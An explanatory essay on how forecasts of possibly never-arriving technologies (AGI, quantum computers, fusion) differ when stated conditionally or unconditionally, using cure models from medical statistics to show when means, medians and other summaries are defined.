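# Forecasting when a technology will arrive if it may never arrive: conditional and unconditional forecasts

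## What does an arrival date mean when the technology may never arrive?

A technology forecast estimates whether, and by when, people will build something that does not yet exist. Forecasters usually give a date, or a probability tied to a date, such as "50% by 2050". If an event is certain to happen, as a person's death is, such a forecast has only one meaning. But a new technology may never arrive, so "50% by 2050" can mean either a 50% chance that the technology will exist by 2050, or a 50% chance that it will exist by then if it is ever built. The dates at which the probability reaches 50% under these two readings can be decades apart.

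In an invented example, a forecaster gives a technology that nobody has built a 60% chance of ever arriving. This is her *probability of eventual arrival*, written p, and the remaining 40%, or 1 − p, is the chance that it never arrives. If the technology does arrive, she expects an average wait of 20 years, and she gives the wait an exponential distribution. This means that, if the technology is going to arrive, its chance of arriving in the coming year is always a little under 5%, however long people have already waited. Few real technologies would have such a constant chance, but assuming one simplifies the arithmetic.

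Her *cumulative probability*, the probability that the technology has arrived by a given date, follows from these numbers. After t years it is

F(t) = p × F₀(t) = 0.6 × (1 − e^(−t/20)),

where F₀ is the cumulative probability in those futures where the technology does arrive. Drawn as a curve, F starts at zero and climbs fastest in the early years. It reaches 24% after 10 years, 38% after 20 and 52% after 40. Then it flattens. After a century it stands at 59.6%, and no amount of further waiting carries it past 60%, because in the other 40% of futures there is nothing to wait for.

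In medical statistics, models with this curve are called cure models and date from the 1940s. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary survival analysis assumes every patient will eventually have the event under study, such as a relapse. A cure model allows for a fraction of patients who never will, and uses the same formula, F(t) = p × F₀(t). But a trial follows many patients, so a plateau can show up in the data, whereas a technology arrives once or not at all, so the forecaster has to supply p from judgement.

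### Two forecasts from one set of beliefs

An *unconditional forecast* counts every future, including those in which the technology never arrives. A *conditional forecast* counts only the futures in which a stated condition holds. The most important condition here is that the technology eventually arrives. Suppose a journalist asks the forecaster when to expect the technology, and she answers "even odds within 14 years". Her answer is correct conditional on arrival, because 1 − e^(−14/20) is about 50%. The unconditional probability that the technology arrives within 14 years is only 30%, because there is a 60% chance that it ever arrives and 60% of 50% is 30%. A reader who takes her answer for an unconditional forecast therefore overestimates the chance by 20 percentage points.

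To turn a conditional probability into an unconditional one, multiply by p; to go back, divide by p. Dates need one more step. A *quantile* is the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, and the *median* is the 50% quantile. Her conditional median is 14 years. The unconditional curve reaches 50% only when the conditional curve has reached 0.5/0.6, or 83%, and that takes 36 years. (Quantiles above 60% do not exist on the unconditional curve, and the unconditional mean has no finite value.)

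Everyday forecasts leave this ambiguous. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a note on the forum LessWrong, discusses the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) is two years away. "Two years" could be the mean wait over the futures in which AGI arrives, or it could be the median, and the note's author guesses that most speakers intend the median. For the invented technology, the mean is 20 years, and the median is 36 years over all futures or 14 over arrival futures only. Forecasters can avoid the ambiguity by giving both a probability of arrival and a median date if the technology arrives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists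 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050.

The year 2100 in that question is a *horizon*, the last date a question covers. A later arrival is counted the same as no arrival. With a horizon of 30 years, the invented technology has a 47% probability of arriving by then. The other 53% combines the 40% chance that it never arrives with a 13% chance that it arrives in year 31 or later. The horizon also changes what "conditional on arrival" means. Among the futures in which the technology arrives within 30 years, the median wait is 10 years, compared with 14 years when later arrivals are included. *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects on Event Probability* (2026) uses a medical model with a horizon fixed in advance, and the model's timing component covers only cases in which the event occurs by then. A forecaster who says "if it arrives" therefore needs to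 specify whether she means ever or by some date.

### What "never" can mean

Two forecasters who both put 40% on never may hold different beliefs about the world. One may think the technology is physically impossible. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) gave the results of an early Delphi study, in which a panel of experts answers successive rounds of questionnaires. One panelist predicted control of gravity. Bauman recalls in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that Gordon and Helmer expressed surprise that the other experts did not reject the idea outright. A more contested case is the quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum effects to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary computers can. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, Kalai (2026) says that computationally superior quantum computers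 are "inherently impossible". Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, know of no fundamental barrier and call a machine able to break current encryption a matter of "when" rather than "if".

A technology may also be possible but never arrive because it is never worth building. Gilinsky and Hubbard (1967), in *On the Economics of Power from Pulsed Fusion Reactors*, calculated the cost of generating electricity from small, controlled fusion explosions. Per ton of explosive yield, it was at least 100 times as high as in the nuclear power stations of the day, even without the extra expense of a reactor able to withstand repeated blasts. Such a technology could still arrive if prices change. Whether it ever arrives also depends on what counts as arrival. The National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* distinguished the scientific feasibility of fusion, which research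 had by then nearly demonstrated, from engineering achievability and reasonable cost, which still needed testing. A forecaster could consistently put p close to 100% for a laboratory demonstration and far lower for a plant that sells electricity at a competitive price.

Project Orion, an American design for a spaceship driven by nuclear explosions behind it, ended for political reasons. Dyson (1965), a physicist who worked on it, wrote in *Science* that the designers believed they had shown a way to explore the solar system at an acceptable cost, but the decision went against them. He later told Retro Report that the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere "meant death to Orion", although by the time of the Senate hearings on the treaty, where he testified, he had come to oppose testing himself. The US Air Force formally ended the project on June 30, 1965, according to a chronology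 published by Answers 2000. Governments can reverse bans and cancellations, though, so even after six decades, saying that Orion will never arrive means predicting that nobody will revive it.

A catastrophe could also prevent a technology from ever arriving. The LessWrong note mentions that a disaster with another cause might come before AGI. No catastrophe large enough to end the search permanently has happened. Some forecasters assume that none will, so their forecasts cover only futures without one.

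Other technologies are merely late. Before 1980, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan under which a demonstration plant could put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000 if a series of test facilities were built on time. Congress wrote the plan into law in 1980, but according to Nuclear News (2002), nobody implemented its provisions. A question asked in 1980 about whether fusion electricity would reach the grid by 2000 would have resolved to "no", but that result would not have shown whether fusion power was impossible or only slow to arrive.

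Current surveys also combine "later" with "never". For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts about a code-breaking quantum computer and arrived at a probability of 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. The remaining 30–49% covers both arrival after 15 years and no arrival at all, and these figures can't be used to separate the two. Asking about longer horizons helps narrow this down, because the cumulative probability rises toward p, so a forecaster's p must be at least as high as the probability she gives for any date. Ivezic (2026), in a commentary on the survey, reports that nearly half the respondents rated arrival within 20 years "extremely likely", which meant more than 99%. Those experts therefore left less than 1% for "never", although nobody asked them about that possibility.

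### Feasibility and timing

Suppose, for simplicity, that the forecaster's 40% chance of no arrival comes entirely from the possibility that the technology is physically impossible. Whether it can work is already settled, though she does not know the answer. If it can, its arrival date still depends on the effort, money and luck of the coming years. Her 30% for year 14 is a weighted average of 50% if the technology is feasible and zero if it is not.

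A single probability for a single date cannot separate doubt about whether the technology will arrive from doubt about when. Suppose a second forecaster is certain that it will arrive but expects an average wait of 39 years. She gives the same probability of arrival by year 14 as the first forecaster, but they disagree about most later years.

| Years from now | First forecaster (p = 60%, average wait 20 years) | Second forecaster (p = 100%, average wait 39 years) |
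|---|---|---|
| 14 | 30% | 30% |
| 30 | 47% | 54% |
| 50 | 55% | 72% |
| 100 | 60% | 92% |

Economic models of research have the same structure. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026), an inventor tries approaches that are either valid or flawed from the start, but can't see which. Steady effort on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at a constant rate, so the wait is exponential if the problem's difficulty is known. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. The inventor also doesn't know how hard the problem is, so a run of failures could mean either that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. In Wu's model the inventor can always pay to think up another approach, so one flawed approach doesn't make the problem unsolvable, and a whole technology is impossible only if every approach to it is flawed.

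Uncertainty about whether a technology is feasible can itself prevent it from arriving. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024) describes the standard model, in which a searcher works on a single project without knowing whether it is good or bad. She grows more pessimistic as failures accumulate and stops after a finite time. She may therefore abandon a good project after a run of bad luck, in which case a feasible technology never arrives.

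The dispute over quantum computers involves uncertainty about both timing and feasibility. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's doubt is almost all about timing. In *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"*, he says he is very confident in the field's basic principles but doesn't know exactly how many years it will take to realise them. Kalai's doubt is about feasibility, and he has tied it to a specific claim about qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. He conjectures that when two qubits are entangled (linked so that neither has a complete description of its own), there is always some chance of noise scrambling both at once, about as large as when a device acts on the pair directly. In standard models, if engineers link the two qubits through a third, scrambling both at once takes two separate faults, so if each fault has a 0.5% chance, the chance of both is 0.0025%.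 Kalai conjectures that linking qubits indirectly cannot reduce the risk in this way. If he is right, this would seriously threaten the error correction that large machines need.

Kalai's claim was already true or false before anyone built a qubit, and he thinks experimenters could test it on present devices, though with difficulty. No experiment run today could similarly settle what year a working machine will appear. But evidence on feasibility can be weaker than it looks. Aaronson writes that with every experimental milestone the worry that Kalai might be right "grows quieter". Craig Gidney, a quantum computing researcher, replied under the post that existing experiments were not especially likely to have revealed a surprise, because ordinary errors at about one in a thousand would make unexpected ones at one in a million very hard to notice. Gidney still expects the sceptics to be proved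 wrong, and gives a probability above 90% that some group will reach an error rate low enough to satisfy him before 2030.

Bans and catastrophes fit neither description neatly, because they can happen before the technology arrives and prevent it from ever arriving. The longer a technology takes, the more likely one of them is to happen first. For example, if a technology is certainly feasible, has an average wait of 20 years, and faces a 1% chance of a permanent ban each year, it arrives before a ban in about 83% of futures, so p is about 83%. If the average wait is 40 years instead, p falls to about 71%, even though the technology is just as feasible and the yearly chance of a ban is the same.

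## Are the mean, the median and the other summary figures still defined?

People usually boil a forecast down to one date, most often a mean or a median. If a technology may never arrive, the mean over all futures no longer gives a date, and the median exists only if the probability of eventual arrival is high enough. Both results follow from the formula for the cumulative probability,

F(t) = p × G(t),

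where G(t) is the cumulative probability conditional on eventual arrival (F₀ in the notation of medical statistics).

### The mean

The mean wait is the sum of every possible wait multiplied by its probability. For the invented technology, with p at 60% and an average wait of 20 years if it arrives, the futures in which it arrives contribute 0.6 × 20 = 12 years. The other 40% of futures have no arrival date. If we count their wait as infinite, the mean is infinite too, as it would be for any p below 100%. If we give them no value, the mean is undefined.

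Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, set out the mathematics behind this choice. The probabilities of all finite waits add up to less than 100%, and statisticians call such a distribution improper or defective. Adding infinity as a possible wait, with probability 1 − p, makes it an ordinary distribution. Vila, Nakano and Dorea regard the difference as one of terminology. It hardly matters to a forecaster, because neither version gives a calendar date as the mean.

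In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, Koby Lewis admits to first reading "two years" as a mean. But a forecast that includes even a small chance of AGI never arriving has no finite mean, so a speaker who allows for that chance must be referring to some other figure.

Computer simulations can hide the problem because a program always returns a number. Suppose the forecaster simulates many futures for the invented technology and stops each run after 100 years. If her program discards the runs in which nothing arrived, it reports a mean of about 19 years. If it enters "100" for those runs, it reports about 52 years. The first number is the mean conditional on arrival within the century, and the second is the mean wait when each wait is capped at 100 years. Neither is the mean over all futures, and the second keeps rising as the runs get longer. With runs of 1,000 years, it would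 be 412 years.

### The median and other quantiles

To find the date by which the cumulative probability reaches a level q, set p × G(t) equal to q. The date is the one at which

G(t) = q/p.

Since G cannot exceed 100%, the quantile exists only if q is below p. If q equals p, it exists only if G reaches 100% by some date, which an exponential distribution never does. For the invented technology, the formula becomes t = −20 × ln(1 − q/p), which gives the following waits in years for different values of p.

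| Probability of eventual arrival (p) | 10% date | 25% date | Median | 75% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 | 5.8 | 13.9 | 27.7 |
| 80% | 2.7 | 7.5 | 19.6 | 55.5 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 10.8 | 35.8 | none |
| 55% | 4.0 | 12.1 | 48.0 | none |
| 50% | 4.5 | 13.9 | none | none |

The top row is also the conditional forecast for every other row, because conditioning on arrival sets p to 100%. As p falls, the median date moves later, slowly at first and then rapidly. Lowering p from 60% to 55%, a change few forecasters could defend or dispute with much confidence, postpones the median by 12 years. At 51% the median is 79 years away, and at 50% there is no median date.

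This makes the unconditional median misleading when p is near one half. For example, two forecasters may agree completely about when the technology will arrive if it does, while one puts p at 51% and the other at 49%. The first then has a median of 79 years from now, and the second has none. Their probabilities of arrival by any given date never differ by more than two percentage points, but a reader who saw only their medians would think they disagreed profoundly.

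Early quantiles move by far fewer years. Lowering p from 100% to 60% delays the 10% date by only a year and a half, from 2.1 to 3.6 years, but delays the median by 22 years. This is because G climbs steeply at first and then flattens. When p is 60%, G has to reach 17% for the overall probability to reach 10%, which happens during the steep climb. For the overall probability to reach 50%, G has to reach 83%, and by then each further percentage point takes longer. In proportion, the change in the 10% date is still large, since 3.6 is over 70% more than 2.1. With an average wait of 200 years instead of 20, the same change in p would postpone the 10% date by 15 years.

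Demographers also encounter missing medians. The DHS Program's *Age at First Marriage*, a guide to calculating marriage statistics from household surveys, includes people who have never married when calculating the median age. It warns that for younger cohorts "there may not be a median", since fewer than half of them may have married. Many single women in their early twenties may still marry, so a missing median for their age group does not mean that half of them will stay single. The guide also gives the percentages who married before the ages of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 25, but omits any age that the youngest members of a group have not reached. Women aged 20 to 24 therefore have figures for 15 and 18 even if fewer than half of them have married, while women aged 15 to 19 have none for 18 or above.

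### The effect of a horizon

The conditional median changes with the horizon even if the forecaster's opinion does not.

For the invented technology, G reaches 63% after 20 years. It reaches half of that, 32%, after 7.6 years. So if the technology arrives within 20 years, it is as likely to arrive before year 7.6 as after. The same calculation gives 12.3 years with a horizon of 50 years, and 13.9 years with no horizon.

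| Condition | Chance that the condition holds | Conditional median | Unconditional probability of arrival by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives within 20 years | 38% | 7.6 years | 19% |
| Arrives within 50 years | 55% | 12.3 years | 28% |
| Ever arrives | 60% | 13.9 years | 30% |

A journalist could accurately report that this forecaster expects the technology in under eight years "if it comes in the next two decades". A reader who missed the condition would think the technology had a 50% chance of arriving in that time, rather than 19%.

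The conditional medians don't depend on p, which cancels when F(t) is divided by F at the horizon. A forecaster who thought the technology had only a 6% chance of ever arriving, but agreed about G, would give the same three dates. So readers can't tell from a conditional date alone whether a forecaster expects the technology to arrive at all.

With a short horizon, a conditional date is not very informative about timing either. Conditional on arrival within 10 years, the forecaster's median is 4.4 years. Someone who expected an average wait of 200 years, ten times the forecaster's, would give 4.9 years, despite thinking arrival within 10 years much less likely. Both medians are close to the midpoint of the 10 years because the chance of arrival is spread almost evenly over a period much shorter than the average wait.

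Converting a forecast with a horizon works as before, except that the multiplier is the probability of arrival by the horizon instead of p. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for AGI are an 80% chance of arrival before 2100 and, if it arrives by then, a median date of 2050. If both figures came from one person, her unconditional probability of arrival by 2050 would be half of 80%, or 40%. Her unconditional median would be the date at which her conditional curve reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That date is later than 2050, but the two figures don't determine how much later, because that depends on the shape of the curve.

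### Which summary figure to use

The conditional mean leaves out p and is sensitive to very late arrivals. Suppose the forecaster decides that in one in twenty of the futures where the technology arrives, the average wait is 500 years instead of 20. Her conditional mean more than doubles, from 20 years to 44, while her conditional median moves from 13.9 years to 14.9. Forecasters seldom know much about what will happen centuries from now, so a figure that depends on those centuries is a poor headline. The conditional mean is useful in medicine, though. *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) compares treatments by the mean survival of the patients they did not cure. Two treatments may cure the same share of patients and still differ in how long the others live.

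Lewis supports the guess that most speakers mean the median by pointing out that the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and the ESPAI survey of AI researchers all use a median when they define their figure. The note describes the median as the point when AGI becomes more likely than not to have arrived. That median is unconditional, so it may not exist. Lewis raises this problem for the mean but not for the median. The note's advice that speakers should occasionally say which figure they are using, and mention any chance of "never" that is too large to neglect, still resolves most of the problem.

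One reader replied to Lewis that "I am usually thinking in terms of mode", the single most likely date, and added that this tends to make timelines look shorter. The invented technology is an extreme case. Its probability of arriving is highest in the first year and falls in every later one, so its mode is right now. A lognormal curve, by contrast, starts near zero, rises to a peak and then trails off slowly. If it has the same conditional median and mean as the invented technology, 13.9 and 20 years, it peaks at 6.7 years. With p at 60%, someone who quoted that peak as her timeline would be giving the technology only a 12% chance of arriving by then.

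The mode has a further problem if "never" counts as a possible outcome. In the invented example, the most likely single year has a probability of 2.9% and "never" has 40%, so "never" is the mode, and it would remain so for any p below about 95%. If the years are grouped into decades, the first decade has a 24% chance, and with a higher p it could become the mode instead. The mode is hard to recommend for this purpose because it depends on how finely the forecaster divides the calendar.

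Capping the times at a chosen point makes the mean usable again. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, describe the medical version, the average survival from the start of a trial up to a chosen point. It equals the area under the survival curve up to that point. If the restricted mean over five years is four years, patients live for four of the next five years on average. Das, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Median and Mean Survival Time in Cancer Clinical Trials*, recommend considering the restricted mean because a trial with few events or short follow-up may never reach its median.

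The capped mean is the expected number of years without the technology during a chosen period. It equals (1 − p) times the cap, plus p times the capped mean in futures where the technology arrives. With a cap of 50 years, the invented technology gives 20 + 11 = 31 years. The capped mean is defined for every p, and it suits someone who must pay for a substitute each year until the technology arrives. A discounted value, in which later years count for less, is also finite. But the capped mean mixes doubt about arrival with doubt about timing. A forecaster who was certain of arrival and expected an average wait of 48 years would also give 31 years, but her cumulative probability by year 100 would be 88%, compared with 60% for the first forecaster. The cap also needs to be stated, because when p is 60%, each extra year added to the cap raises the result by at least 0.4 years.

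Probabilities by fixed dates, such as the invented technology's 24% within 10 years and 55% within 50, avoid most of these difficulties. Each is defined whatever p is, covers all futures, and changes only slightly when the forecaster's beliefs change slightly. Cancer researchers use a similar measure, the share of patients alive at set times. *Comparison of Long-term Survival Benefits in Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor* discusses survival at one, two or five years, alongside the restricted mean, as a way to capture long-term benefits in trials of drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Median survival is the time by which half the patients have died, so it can fail to show the benefit of a treatment that keeps a minority alive for many years.

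A list of probabilities for fixed dates doesn't show how the probability left after the last date is split between later arrival and no arrival. For the hypothetical technology, a list that ends at 50 years leaves 45%, and readers need a separate figure for p to know that 40 of those 45 percentage points are the probability that it never arrives. The list also doesn't give readers a single number to remember, which is presumably why medians remain popular.

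### Where statisticians first met the problem

J. W. Boag seems to have been the first, in 1949, to model waiting times for an event that might never happen, according to *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024). In records he had collected from several cancer centres in England, the survival times of patients who died of the disease fitted a lognormal curve quite well. But he reasoned that in a sample of patients treated early, a large group would also be alive and free of symptoms ten years later, and the natural conclusion would be that treatment had permanently cured some of them. He therefore assumed that a fixed proportion of patients would never die of the cancer and that the survival times of the rest followed the lognormal curve.

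Boag tried this on 121 women with breast cancer. An exponential curve for the uncured women fitted slightly better than the lognormal, so his data are a real example of the formula used for the invented technology. He kept the lognormal because it also described the other cancers in his records. Berkson and Gage published a mixture of the same kind in 1952, and Vila and colleagues still use it as their example of an improper distribution. In their notation p is the share of patients who are cured, the opposite of its meaning here.

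When Maller and colleagues replotted Boag's data, the curve of deaths levelled off, leaving an estimated 30% of the women cured (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). Plateaus in medical data are rarely completely flat. In this case, deaths seemed to have stopped after about 90 months, but one more woman died at 120.6 months. The curve can also end below 100% by chance when nobody is cured.

Estimating the cured share requires sufficient follow-up, which means that observation lasts at least as long as the longest possible wait among the patients who will have the event. If it ends sooner, some patients are event-free because they are cured and others because their event has yet to come, and the records don't show which are which. Statisticians call these observations censored, because they know only that the event had not happened when observation stopped.

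A low p can be mistaken for a long wait. Suppose researchers follow 200 patients for five years, where p is the share who will eventually relapse and the time to relapse among those patients is exponentially distributed.

| Share who will ever relapse (p) | Average wait if they relapse | Expected relapses in 5 years | Share relapsed after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 years | 24 | 30% |
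| 60% | 20 years | 27 | 55% |
| 100% | 33 years | 28 | 78% |

The three cases begin with the same relapse rate, because p divided by the average wait is 3% a year in each. Chance typically moves the five-year count by about five patients in either direction, so a trial that recorded 26 relapses would be consistent with all three cases. Over 50 years, their results differ widely. Early data are mostly useful for estimating the ratio of p to the average wait. Estimating p itself requires data from the plateau, which comes much later.

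Mudunkotuwa and colleagues show the same thing with real patients. Their main example is one arm of an acute myeloid leukaemia trial, with 261 adults. The events were death, relapse, or finishing the first treatment without reaching remission. With the data cut off at one year, the curve was still falling and had no plateau. Over the full seven years, the last event came at 4.6 years, and about a third of the patients remained event-free. The fitted model estimated that 32% of patients were cured and that only 0.2% of the uncured had yet to have an event at the end of that period. By comparison, 5% of the invented technology's arrivals come after year 60, so even an observer who could watch thousands of its parallel histories would need to wait about that long to see the plateau clearly.

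Estimates made too early can err in either direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues cite a study by Othus and others that fitted cure models to six cancer trials at two times. The early estimates of mean survival could be meaningfully higher or lower than the later ones, so no standard correction would have fixed them.

Formal tests can mislead. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients in two groups, all of whom would eventually have the event, so the true cured share was zero. The risk rose and fell, coming close to zero every four units of time. Putter and Andersen first ended follow-up during one of these lulls. Standard tests then indicated both a real plateau and sufficient follow-up, and the fitted model estimated that 56% of one group and 54% of the other were cured. When they extended follow-up to the next lull, the tests gave the same results,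 but the estimates fell to about 25%.

Putter and Andersen concede that their curve looks contrived, and most diseases do not come in such regular waves. But research on a technology may well have lulls, when money runs out or one approach fails before anybody has found the next. A lull can look like a plateau to people living through it, and the simulation shows why it can be a mistake to treat that as evidence that p is low.

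Even a perfectly known curve would not reveal its cause. The paper on *survextrap*, a software package for extending survival curves beyond the data, points out that the curve of a cure model can arise from two kinds of patient, or from patients who all face the same risk, which fades towards zero. Similarly, one forecaster may think that the invented technology is impossible with probability 40% and otherwise has a constant chance of arriving each year. Another may think that it is certainly possible, but that its yearly chance will fall from 3% now to 1.8% in 20 years and 0.8% in 40, as people lose interest. Both forecasters would give the same cumulative probability for every date, and therefore the same quantiles.

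To get data on p, a forecaster could treat past proposals as the patients and count how many of the technologies that engineers seriously proposed in, say, the 1950s and 1960s have since arrived. These data would be censored too. She would have to list both Project Orion and commercial fusion power as "not yet", and she couldn't tell from the list which of them, if either, will never arrive.

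## Conditional on what?

Many published forecasts depend on a condition other than arrival. A forecaster may give a date on the assumption that research funding continues, that no war interrupts the work, or that nobody deliberately slows it down. Readers need to know whether anybody will be able to tell that the assumption held, and whether its failure would rule the technology out or only delay it.

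### Can anyone observe that the condition held?

"Arrives by 2100" is the easiest condition to check, and checking it requires only a clear definition of the technology. If the technology appears in 2060, the condition is met then, and if it has not appeared by the end of 2100, the condition has failed. An arrival would also confirm "ever arrives", but that condition is harder to check because a technology that has not arrived by a given date could still arrive later.

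Feasibility in principle has the same asymmetry. A working machine proves that the technology was feasible. A long run of failures doesn't prove that it is infeasible, although a physical argument such as Kalai's might. With some technologies, such as digital minds, people could succeed and still disagree about whether they had. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and others about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 4.5% chance that somebody would have created one by 2025, the year of the survey, and Caviola and Saad conclude that there is a non-negligible probability that digital minds already exist.

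Respondents to the survey gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and, in a separate question, 73% that anyone will ever create one. A third question covered creation by particular years, and the medians were 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. Some respondents complained that "possible in principle" is ambiguous, since it could mean consistent with logic or consistent with the laws of nature.

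Asking both questions separates doubt about feasibility from other doubts. The mean answers were 86.4% for possibility and 70.7% for creation. Dividing the second by the first gives an 82% chance of creation if digital minds are possible. The remaining 18% comes from obstacles such as catastrophes, regulation, a deliberate decision not to create digital minds, or a lack of any reason to. The 82% is an average over the respondents that gives more weight to those who think digital minds are likely to be possible. The medians give 81%, but that ratio has no exact meaning because the median respondent may differ between the two questions.

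Some surveys instead define arrival as feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the ESPAI survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran with 2,778 AI researchers. The survey asked when 39 tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Respondents were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A task could therefore become feasible without anyone noticing, if no laboratory had tried it.

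The condition that nothing goes badly wrong is vaguer. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked 170 respondents in 2012 and 2013 when they expected an AI that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A nuclear war would clearly break this condition. A pandemic that closed laboratories for a year might or might not, and the same is true of a ban on AI research that left the rest of science alone. Müller and Bostrom quote an earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, which assumed only that "no global catastrophe halts progress". That condition still allows for a local war or a national ban, and even for a global catastrophe, as long as it doesn't halt progress.

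Funding is easier to check because governments publish their budgets. Nobody carried out the American fusion plan of 1980, for example, so its condition failed, and the missed date is little evidence of whether the engineers' schedule was realistic. But a funding condition needs to be specific, because "funding continues" could mean the same number of dollars each year, the same amount after inflation, or whatever the researchers turn out to need.

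The hardest condition to check is that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress, adopted it in August 2026. A law that halted AI research would show that the condition had failed. But to confirm that it held, someone would have to compare the actual pace with the fastest possible pace, which nobody can measure. Taken literally, the condition will almost certainly fail, since any large project loses some time for non-technical reasons. The group's own example, that governments do not intervene to slow AI down, is much easier to check.

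The group admits that its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. Its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some were explicitly assuming there would be none. Part of any difference between the group's old and new dates may therefore come from a change in what the forecasts were conditional on.

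### Recovering the unconditional forecast

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster uses the law of total probability. Let A mean that the technology arrives by some date and C mean that the condition holds. Then

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × (1 − P(C)),

where the vertical bar means "given". The law splits the future into two groups, one in which the condition holds and one in which it fails, and adds up the chance of arrival in each.

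If C is "the technology ever arrives", the second term is zero, because a technology that never arrives can't arrive by 2050. The term is also zero if C is "the technology is feasible in principle", or if C is "the technology arrives by 2100" and the forecast is for a date no later than 2100. With these conditions, multiplying the conditional forecast by P(C) gives the correct unconditional forecast. With most others it doesn't, because the technology can still arrive when the condition fails.

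Suppose engineers propose a new kind of fusion reactor, and a government will decide next month whether to fund it until it works. An expert puts the chance that it will at 60%. She is certain that somebody will build the reactor eventually. She expects the wait to average 20 years with government funding and 60 years if private investors have to carry on alone. As with the invented technology, the waits are exponentially distributed.

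| Years from now | If the government pays | If it does not | Unconditional probability | First term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 50% | 21% | 39% | 30% |
| 50 | 92% | 57% | 78% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 81% | 92% | 60% |

The unconditional forecast for year 14 is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 21%, or about 38%. The 50% applies only if there is government money. Multiplying it by the 60% chance of that money gives 30%, which is too low because it assumes that no reactor will be built without government money.

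The second mistake gets worse with time. The last column is exactly the curve of the invented technology, which levels off at 60%. The shortcut has therefore added a 40% chance of "never" that the expert doesn't believe in. It also puts the median at 36 years, when her true unconditional median is about 20 or 21.

Surveys often report only P(A | C), and readers have to guess the rest. The law of total probability still limits what the unconditional probability can be. If the expert had said nothing about private investors, her unconditional probability for year 14 would have to lie between 30%, if the reactor could not arrive without government money, and 70%, if it were certain to arrive without it. The upper limit drops to 50% if losing the money cannot make arrival more likely. That assumption is usually safe for funding but less safe for disruptions, since a war can lead governments to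 spend heavily on a technology they had neglected.

In drug development, the answer can depend on exactly what is being forecast. Developers commonly separate the probability that regulators approve a drug from the time approval takes if it comes. Suppose a candidate drug has a 10% chance of approval and, if it is approved, a 50% chance of approval within seven years. Its overall chance of approval within seven years is then 5%, with no second term to add because a drug that fails never reaches the market. But patients want to know whether they will have *any* treatment in seven years, and another company's drug could provide one. If there is a 20% chance of that when this candidate has not been approved by then, patients have a 24% chance of having a treatment.

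The law can also be used to test explanations of survey results. The 2023 ESPAI survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. Although the two milestones sound nearly identical, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues point out that only respondents to the tasks question were told to assume no major negative disruption to science, so conceivably the occupations answers are later because respondents expected a disruption.

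For that to be the whole explanation, the respondents would have had to be very pessimistic. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recalculates the pooled curves. With the original method, the forecast for occupations reaches only 20% in 2051, four years after the forecast for tasks reaches 50%. Even if a disruption always prevented automation by 2051, respondents would have had to put the chance of avoiding one below 40%, since 40% of 50% is already 20%. Similarly, the curve for tasks passes 20% in 2031 and the one for occupations reaches 10% in 2037, which would require a better than even chance of a major disruption within 14 years of the survey. These calculations are rough because they treat averages over many people as the beliefs of one person. But they suggest that the condition accounts for only part of the gap, and that most of it comes from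 other differences in how the survey asked the two questions.

### Catastrophes as competing events

A forecaster who writes "assuming no catastrophe" may be imagining a world where catastrophes can't happen, or she may be excluding the futures in which a catastrophe comes before the technology. Medical statisticians have studied this distinction closely because a patient at risk of dying from one disease may die of something else first.

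A *competing event* makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man who has died of heart disease can no longer die of prostate cancer. *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to distinguish the risk "without elimination" of competing events, which is the chance of dying of prostate cancer in the actual world, from the risk "under elimination", which is the chance if doctors had somehow abolished all other causes of death.

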